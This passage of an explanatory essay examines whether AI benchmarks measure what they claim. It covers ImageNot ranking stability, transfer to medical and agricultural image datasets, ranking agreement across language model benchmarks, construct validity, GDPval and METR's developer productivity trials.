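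Salaudeen and Hardt also trained nine neural network designs from scratch on the new pictures, ranging from AlexNet to designs of the early 2020s. Because they knew the ImageNet ranking in advance, they might have kept adjusting a model until it ranked where they expected. To prevent this, they set the same number of tuning runs for every design beforehand.

All nine designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Their accuracy was much lower, at about 40 to 60 per cent compared with 57 to 85 per cent on ImageNet, but their relative gains over AlexNet were nearly identical. The best design was about one and a half times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets. When Salaudeen and Hardt plotted each design's improvement over AlexNet on one dataset against its improvement on the other, the slope was 1.01 and the correlation 0.99.

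Nine designs can finish in 362,880 different orders, so luck is not a plausible explanation for the matching rankings. Salaudeen and Hardt conclude that a field built around their noisy dataset would have recognised the same advances. The experiment only partly supports this, because they picked designs that were already influential, most of them because they had done well on ImageNet. The comparison included no designs that researchers had dropped because of poor ImageNet scores, and such a design might have done well on the new dataset. Hashtag studies have the same weakness when they include only hashtags that became popular.

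Salaudeen and Hardt limit their claim to using benchmarks to compare designs, and say it should not be extended to using scores as measures of ability.

### Pictures that did not come from the web

ImageNet and ImageNot both consist of pictures that people had put online. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) looked instead at images that scientists, doctors and farmers' advisers need to classify. They took 19 models already trained on ImageNet, with accuracies from 57 to 83 per cent, and trained each further on six such datasets. They tuned every model extensively so that a poor result would not simply reflect poor settings.

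Across all 19 models, higher ImageNet scores seemed to go with higher scores on the other datasets, but this relationship mostly disappeared among models above 70 per cent on ImageNet. The last column of the table shows how many points, out of 100, the score on each dataset rose for each extra point on ImageNet.

| Dataset | What the model has to do | Correlation | Gain per ImageNet point |
|---|---|---|---|
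| Human Protein Atlas | Identify proteins in microscope images | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Caltech Camera Traps | Name the animal a camera trap has photographed | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| SIIM-ISIC Melanoma | Detect skin cancer | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Cassava Leaf Disease | Diagnose diseased cassava plants | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| APTOS 2019 Blindness | Grade eye damage from diabetes | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| EuroSAT | Classify land use from satellite images | 0.05 | 0.00 |

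A model that scores ten points higher on ImageNet would gain about three points on proteins but only a fifth of a point on cassava. These gains are more informative than the correlations here, because leaving out weaker models tends to lower a correlation even when the underlying relationship is unchanged.

A flat line can also mean that a dataset is too easy, as is probably the case for EuroSAT, where most models were over 99 per cent accurate. The eye images were not too easy, since extra training data, larger images and more variation in the training pictures improved results by at least 0.03 on a scale that ends at 1. Switching to a model design that did better on ImageNet did not help. For skin cancer, the result depends on the metric. The models followed their ImageNet order more closely when Fang and colleagues measured plain accuracy instead of the competition's official metric.

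### How the image results fit together

Some of the disagreement between ImageNot and the real-world datasets comes from the range of models tested. Both studies found large gains between AlexNet and later designs. Fang and colleagues found that progress on four of their six datasets nearly stopped after VGG, a 2014 design. Seven of the nine designs in the ImageNot experiment rank above VGG. But those seven also kept their order on ImageNot, so the range of models can't be the whole explanation.

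Fang and colleagues cite a study by Tuggener and colleagues that trained 500 designs from scratch on other datasets, several of which did not come from the web. The designs' accuracy on those datasets correlated poorly with their accuracy on ImageNet, so retraining is not the explanation either. The study tested far more designs than the nine famous ones, so the perfect match on ImageNot looks like a favourable case.

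Fang and colleagues think the source of the pictures matters most. An earlier study by Kornblith and colleagues found that ImageNet accuracy predicted results well on 12 other datasets, all from the web. Visual resemblance to ImageNet seems a poor guide to which datasets benefit from better ImageNet models. Cassava leaves look more like ImageNet's pictures than stained proteins do, but proteins benefited the most.

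In the skill model, the web datasets seem to require one skill and the practical datasets partly another. Fang and colleagues found some support for this. On every practical dataset except EuroSAT, a model's average result on the others helped predict its performance, even after they controlled for its ImageNet accuracy. Someone choosing a model for medical images should therefore give more weight to results on other practical datasets than to a small lead on ImageNet.

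### Do rankings hold for language models?

The designs in the ImageNot experiment all trained on the same pictures, whereas each language model has its own training data. A model may therefore score higher because it was trained on more questions similar to those in the test, which Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call "training on the test task". This differs from contamination because the model may never have seen the test questions. The researchers corrected for the difference in training by giving every model the same relevant training before the test. Newer models had scored higher than older ones of the same scale on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, but this advantage disappeared after the correction.

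Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, measured how much unequal preparation changes rankings. They ranked 61 language models on 24 benchmarks and compared every pair of rankings. The average Kendall's τ was 0.52, which Zhang calls "a modest correlation at best". Leaving ties aside, two rankings place a share (1 − τ) / 2 of model pairs in opposite orders, which is 24 per cent at the average τ.

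They then trained each model on a benchmark's own training examples before testing it. The average τ rose to 0.76, which halved the disagreement to 12 per cent. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a similar correction that needs no training examples. This correction brought the rankings on two sets of mathematical word problems, GSM8K and MathQA, much closer together.

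The corrected ranking is useful to a company that plans to train a model further. Someone who will use a model as it comes needs to know how it performs without the extra training. Zhang and colleagues recommend the ordinary test for that purpose, so the lower figure of 0.52 is the relevant one for these users. Both figures measure agreement between benchmarks. If all 24 benchmarks shared a fault, such as leaving out the person who uses the answer, their rankings could agree perfectly and still be wrong for real use.

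Results for current models look similar but rest on few cases. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) ranks five models using conversations in European languages and compares that ranking with their rankings on four other tests. It reports a τ of 0.60 against LMArena, where people vote on models' answers, 0.40 against the science questions of GPQA Diamond, 0.20 against Humanity's Last Exam and 0.00 against BrowseComp, a test of finding information online. Five models make only ten pairs, so the rankings agreed on eight, seven, six and five pairs respectively. Two random orders of five models would agree on at least eight pairs about 12 per cent of the time.

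Leaderboards can also agree just because they include some of the same tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) compares an agent leaderboard with four other benchmarks and removes overlapping tasks before calculating the correlation with two of them.

When many tests are combined into one ranking, adding weak models can change the order at the top, as Hardt points out for some popular benchmarks. Suppose model A beats model B on two tests and loses on a third. A leads with an average rank of 1.33, against 1.67 for B. Now add two weak models that come last on the first two tests but finish between B and A on the third. A falls to fourth on that test and its average rank becomes 2, while B's stays at 1.67. B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed. Averaging raw scores avoids this problem, but a test with a wide spread of scores can then dominate the result.

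Companies can also influence rankings. Lotfi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues, which found that undisclosed private testing gave a few providers an advantage on a leaderboard. The stable rankings of the ImageNet era are therefore weak grounds for trusting one language model's small lead over another today.

### What shared tests discourage

A shared benchmark lets a small group with a good idea show that it can compete with the largest laboratories' methods, without first paying for a dataset or persuading a sceptical committee. Wide use also brings scrutiny to the benchmark itself. Researchers know so much about the faults of ImageNet because so many of them used it, and Koch and colleagues accept that a field must concentrate to some extent on a benchmark to find out whether it is any good.

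Shared benchmarks make it hard to continue work that doesn't score well. Lotfi and colleagues argue that ideas often become valuable for a purpose nobody had in mind, and have to last through years in which they look uncompetitive. Around 2000, neural networks did worse on the benchmarks of the day than a rival method called support vector machines, and much of the field turned away from neural networks. Researchers had also tried neural networks for translation by 1997, but statistical systems dominated for many years afterwards. A new method had to match systems that had already been tuned for years.

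Lotfi and colleagues also cite the 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce images and another learns to spot the fakes. The paper did not claim to produce better images than existing methods. A reviewer doubted it was strong enough for the conference, but it became one of the most cited works in machine learning.

These cases are weaker evidence than they first appear. The conference accepted the 2014 paper. Neural translation needed computing power and data that were not available in 1997, and once they were, it outperformed other methods on benchmarks. Neural networks returned to favour largely because AlexNet won the ImageNet benchmark competition in 2012, and without a shared test, researchers might have taken longer to notice how well they worked.

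All three ideas also succeeded in the end. The real loss would be the good ideas that researchers abandoned over a poor score and never took up again, and hardly anyone can say how many there were. Koch and colleagues found that researchers had built many datasets for their own problems and then left them mostly unused. Someone could start looking there, by rerunning well-known methods on the neglected datasets to see whether the familiar winners still win.

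Lotfi and colleagues expect the drawbacks of relying on benchmarks to grow as researchers turn from testing what machines can do to testing whether they can do it safely. People have to agree on what counts as safe before they can score it, and nobody has established that progress on safety benchmarks tracks real progress. Hardt's defence is also weaker for safety, because a correct ranking can identify the safest of five models without showing that any of them is safe enough to release.

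## Matching a test to the task it stands for

A school or hospital that wants to use a system needs to know how well it will do a particular job there, which even a correct ranking doesn't show. Several methods can bring the evidence closer to that job, and they differ greatly in the effort they require. Claiming less takes almost no effort, while a trial with the people who will use the system can take months.

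### Claiming less

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Emily Denton, Alex Hanna and two colleagues argue that no dataset can support a claim of general ability, because every dataset is finite and comes from a particular setting. They compare benchmarks that people treat as tests of general abilities to the museum in the children's book that inspired the paper's title. The museum supposedly contains everything in the world, but when the Muppet Grover thinks he has seen it all, he opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outside.

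Raji and colleagues include among their cases GLUE, a set of English-language tests that its makers presented as a general evaluation of language understanding. They would expect the makers of a benchmark that tested general abilities to have chosen its tasks systematically, or from a theory of the ability. In their view, the selection instead "looks more like samples of convenience", which each team built from whatever it had available.

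A finite sample can represent a larger task if it is a fair one. Nobody has a list of all the occasions on which people understand language, so nobody can check whether GLUE samples them fairly. The argument therefore counts against claims of general ability, not claims about a job that someone can describe and sample. Raji and colleagues do not deny that benchmarks are useful, and they point out that the shared tests of the 1980s had practical targets such as speech recognition.

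Freiesleben and Zezulka set out a way to fit a claim to the evidence. They write it as

M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) is the measured scores of a set of models F, A is the assumptions and I is the conclusion. The scores support the conclusion only together with the assumptions. A researcher states the conclusion precisely, lists the assumptions it needs, gathers evidence for and against each one, and then cuts the conclusion back to what the evidence supports.

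The procedure applies to low scores too. In the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers tried to predict events in young people's lives, and every model did badly. Some researchers wondered whether such events are unpredictable in principle. The low scores support that conclusion only if the sample was large enough and the data included the important causes.

How much evidence a claim needs depends on the decision it informs. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* distinguishes using a score to improve a system from using it to certify that the system is ready. A developer who misreads a score may waste a training run, but a wrong certificate can harm people who had no part in the test. Regulators are in the hardest position because, unlike a company, they often can't try out a system before they decide. Narrowing the claim protects them from overstatement but gives them no new information about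 the system.

### What a review of 445 benchmarks found

Better benchmarks could supply some of that information. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews how researchers build benchmarks for language models. A keyword search of titles and abstracts narrowed 46,114 articles from six leading conferences to 2,189. A language model cut these to 522, which 29 experts read, keeping 445. Two experts independently read each of 46 papers. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the review's percentages are approximate.

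Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Convenience samples were the only source for 12.3 per cent of the benchmarks and one of several sources for another 27.0 per cent. The paper's recommendations mention only the 27 per cent, but the two groups together make up 39 per cent. Bean and colleagues illustrate the problem with AIME, a mathematics competition in which contestants may not use calculators, so the organisers choose numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on those problems would not predict how well it handles larger numbers, which are harder for language models.

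Only 16 per cent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Readers of the others could not tell whether a small lead was due to chance.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations and apply them to GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems.

| Recommendation | What they found in GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Define the ability | Clear definition, but the score mixes reading comprehension with logical reasoning |
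| Measure only that ability | The problems also require arithmetic. The makers gave their own model a calculator but did not build one into the benchmark |
| Choose representative items | Writers worked from varied prompts, but there are no reworded versions of the same question |
| State the limits of reused data | The makers wrote all the items from scratch |
| Prepare for contamination | No secret items, and models do significantly worse on new questions of the same kind |
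| Use statistics | Many items, with several runs per model |
| Analyse the errors | No analysis |
| Justify the benchmark | A comparison with earlier mathematics datasets, but no account of how school problems relate to reasoning in general |

They conclude that GSM8K is generally a valid test of school mathematics, and that people need to be clearer when they use it to make claims about logical reasoning.

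Most of this advice is easy to follow. But the review recorded what papers reported, and did not test whether benchmarks that follow the advice are better at predicting real performance. It also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

### Evidence that a benchmark measures the right thing

Suppose an accountancy firm wants a language model to fill in clients' tax forms and is considering a benchmark of 500 tax questions to test it. The firm could look for three kinds of evidence that the score is relevant to filling in the forms.

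Content evidence comes from comparing the benchmark with the work. The firm's accountants could check whether the questions cover the kinds of clients they see, including the self-employed and people who have lost their receipts. They would also check that a model loses more points for failing to declare a second income than for a rounding error. The comparison takes a few days of expert time, but it can't show how a model gets its answers, so it could miss a shortcut like those that one-question rules exposed in the Twitter bot datasets.

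Convergent evidence is agreement between benchmarks meant to measure the same thing. If a second team has independently built a tax benchmark, both benchmarks should rank models in much the same order. They should also agree with each other more than with tests of something else, such as general knowledge. This difference is called discriminant evidence.

Desai and colleagues, whose comparison of rankings cast doubt on the bias benchmark BBQ, found that this kind of evidence is often missing. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with one another, and benchmarks of the same safety concept often agreed only weakly. Across tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared answer format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared subject (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). Two multiple-choice tax benchmarks might therefore agree because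 both are multiple choice, and the firm would learn more from a second benchmark with a different format.

The method can also provide evidence that a benchmark measures what it is meant to. OR-Bench tests whether models refuse harmless requests. Its average correlation with other tests of excessive refusal was 0.52 to 0.62 higher than with tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension. The whole study took about 1,050 hours on high-end AI chips. Desai and colleagues have published their data, so the maker of a new benchmark can run it on some of the same models and compare the results with fairly little computing.

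Predictive evidence comes from comparing scores with later results on the job. Scores that are far too high can still be useful if they are too high by about the same amount each time. Suppose the firm has already used five models, and the share of forms each filled in correctly was 14 to 21 percentage points below its benchmark score, with an average gap of 18. The firm can then expect a new model that scores 90 per cent to get about 72 per cent of forms right.

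This is the most relevant evidence for the firm, but it requires records of real performance, which people often use benchmarks to avoid collecting. The records can also go out of date. If a developer trains its next model on thousands of questions like those in the benchmark, the model's benchmark score may rise without the model getting any better at clients' tax forms.

### Whether abilities need a theory

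The accountancy firm can describe the job it cares about, but someone who says that a model can reason has no single job to check. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues that such claims need a theory of how abilities relate to one another. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl called this kind of theory a nomological network in 1955. In such a network, "reasoning" gets its meaning from its links to other abilities and to observable tasks.

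Freiesleben suggests starting with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities. The theory groups narrow tasks, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, under broad abilities such as reasoning and working memory. A general factor at the top helps explain why people who do well on one ability tend to do well on others. Researchers would build and check a benchmark for each narrow task, then combine the scores for each broad ability, such as reasoning, into a weighted average. They would then test whether these averages relate to one another as the theory predicts. For example, reasoning should correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence.

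The obvious objection is that this theory is about people. Some studies suggest that language models are very good at reasoning and very poor at working memory, a combination the theory does not predict. Freiesleben accepts that a network for language models may differ, but starts with the human one because people who hear that a model can "reason" will understand the word as they would of a person.

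A second difficulty is that when the data contradict the theory, either the benchmarks or the theory could be at fault. The result from Desai and colleagues is an example. If reasoning and knowledge benchmarks can't be told apart, the benchmarks may be poor, or the two abilities may rise together in language models. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because machine learning has much less experience than psychology in designing tests. That is a sensible starting point, but it can't establish which explanation is correct.

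The psychologist Denny Borsboom rejects the whole approach, arguing that a test measures an ability only if the ability exists and causes the scores, and that no number of correlations can establish this. Freiesleben replies that it is hard to say what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an inner attribute, but that talking about abilities can still help people predict what a model will do.

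Since the theory is so unsettled, it seems wise to avoid relying on it where possible. The accountancy firm doesn't need to rely on it, because a record of correctly completed forms is good evidence whether or not the model "reasons".

### Writing assumptions down and testing them in turn

A benchmark's makers know things about it that prospective users don't. Raman and colleagues, who broke down the fall in accuracy in the patient trial, propose that makers publish this information on a BenchmarkCard. The card records who wrote the examples, whether they contain all the necessary information, whether the model gets one message or a conversation, whether its answer counts as the final decision, and what outcome the benchmark measures. The makers fill it in once, and each prospective user then adds a column recording whether the same conditions hold where they work.

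For the patient trial's scenarios, seven doctors with an average of 24 years' experience wrote and reviewed the examples (first column). Real patients write their own messages (second column), so this condition does not hold.

Makers could also help by recording the software around the model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with the standard software but 99.9 per cent with a different setup, EconoTimes reported in October 2026.

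Raman and colleagues would then test the doubtful assumptions in stages, starting with the easiest to test. The accountancy firm could replace the benchmark's tidy documents with real client files and measure how far accuracy falls. Next it could let the model ask clients for missing papers. If accuracy holds up or the firm can fix the problem, it would move on to a more demanding test, an experiment with its accountants to see what they do with the model's entries.

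Raman and colleagues argue that all this need not cost too much, because the early stages require only a few samples from real use. A few samples are enough to find large problems. But if a model gets 80 per cent of 50 client files right, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, so a ten-point drop could easily go unnoticed. A model that passes an early stage still needs the later ones, since the accountants might ignore correct entries.

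They also answer the objection that benchmarks have served the rest of machine learning well. They say that developers in fields such as coding can reproduce the conditions of real use in a test, whereas in healthcare the result depends on how patients behave. This overstates the contrast, because maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed SWE-bench's tests. Programmers who want to know whether a patch is worth merging also have to study what people do with it.

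Raman and colleagues describe BenchmarkCards as "proposed but not validated". Benchmark makers would also fill in the cards for their own benchmarks, and they have little reason to look hard for assumptions that make a benchmark less attractive.

### Work that practitioners set and mark

Another approach is to take the test items from people's jobs. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) describes a benchmark that OpenAI built from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Practitioners also judge the results, such as reports and spreadsheets.

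In October 2025, the best models on GDPval were approaching professionals in the quality of their finished work, and performance had been improving at a roughly steady rate. A year later, OpenAI did not report a GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes.

GDPval leaves out much of what surrounds a piece of work. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better when given more context. In an office, somebody has to find that context, often by asking a colleague or noticing that the client has asked for the wrong thing. Judging the finished document also can't show what happens after someone relies on it.

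The public part of GDPval has 220 tasks, an average of five per occupation, which is too few to support a claim about any single occupation. Expert judges are expensive, so OpenAI also offers an automatic grader. The grader is another stand-in, this time for the experts, so researchers who use it should check how often it agrees with them.

A benchmark's designers also have to decide which jobs to include. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) call it a mistake to choose jobs by their share of the economy or from an official list of occupations. They expect AI to earn most of its early revenue in a few fields, so their rival benchmark covers areas such as chip design and quantitative trading and omits government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12 per cent in November 2026. Each way of choosing jobs is reasonable for a different purpose. An investor may care most about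 chip design, but an insurance company can't use the 12 per cent score to judge how well AI would do its work.

An employer can avoid this problem by testing models on its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises professional outputs that "match industry standards". Both statements can be true, because an industry's standard for a document may be lower than Epoch's standard for an employee.

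Epoch's finding is specific to Epoch, but any organisation that can spare staff to mark the results can use its method. Those staff already know what they would accept from a colleague.

### Developers who would not work without AI

Field trials go further and measure what happens when people use AI in their own work. In the best-known trial, run between February and June 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers list 246 jobs from their own projects, and randomly decided for each job whether the developer could use AI. Jobs took 19 per cent longer when developers could use AI, a result few people expected.

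METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. In those results, a minus sign means jobs took less time with AI.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
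| Late 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with no speedup. METR still thinks AI probably helped developers more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers the new figures an unreliable measure of how much.

The problem was that developers had come to depend on AI. More of them refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without it. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had chosen not to submit some jobs for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Another finished none of the jobs assigned to "no AI". METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

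In an invented example, a developer has ten jobs that would each take ten hours by hand. AI saves half an hour on each of six jobs and eight hours on each of the other four, cutting the total from 100 hours to 65. If the developer submits only the first six, the trial records a cut from 60 hours to 57, which is 5 per cent instead of 35. The same selection effect made ImageNet's pictures look alike, except that here the people in the study did the selecting.

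METR thinks its estimates are probably too low for this reason, but that the error is limited because only a minority of jobs and developers went missing. A reanalysis gives some idea of the error's size. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a speedup of 6 per cent over all the submitted jobs and 12 per cent for those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, a difference consistent with METR's explanation. The jobs that developers held back may have had much larger speedups, but no reanalysis can recover those jobs.

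Developers often worked on something else while they waited for an agent, which also made it hard to say how long either job had taken.

The first trial was also less conclusive than its headline suggested. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates that, if the effect of AI varied between trials as much as effects do in medicine and economics, repeat trials might find that developers using AI take anywhere from 55 per cent less time to 193 per cent more. That range depends on an assumption borrowed from other fields, but it is a good reason not to treat 16 developers as representative of the whole profession.

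METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster and were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Participants could no longer hold back tasks, since they all had the same one. But the researchers chose the task, as benchmark makers do, and the result doesn't show how either model compares with no AI.

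Studies like these take longer and cost more than running a benchmark. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* estimates that testing people with each new model on 50 one-hour tasks would cost about $10,000, and perhaps ten times that for experts in a valuable field.

Surveys are cheaper to run than timed trials. In METR's 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median answers implied that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, but METR warns that there are reasons to doubt the size of the effect. METR also distinguishes the change in the value of people's work from the speedup on jobs they did before they had AI and the speedup on jobs they do now. If someone uses AI to build in an hour a chart that would once have taken a week, the speedup is about fortyfold, but it adds very little value if nobody would have paid for a week's work on the chart. A trial that times jobs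 therefore uses time as a stand-in for the benefit that an employer wants.
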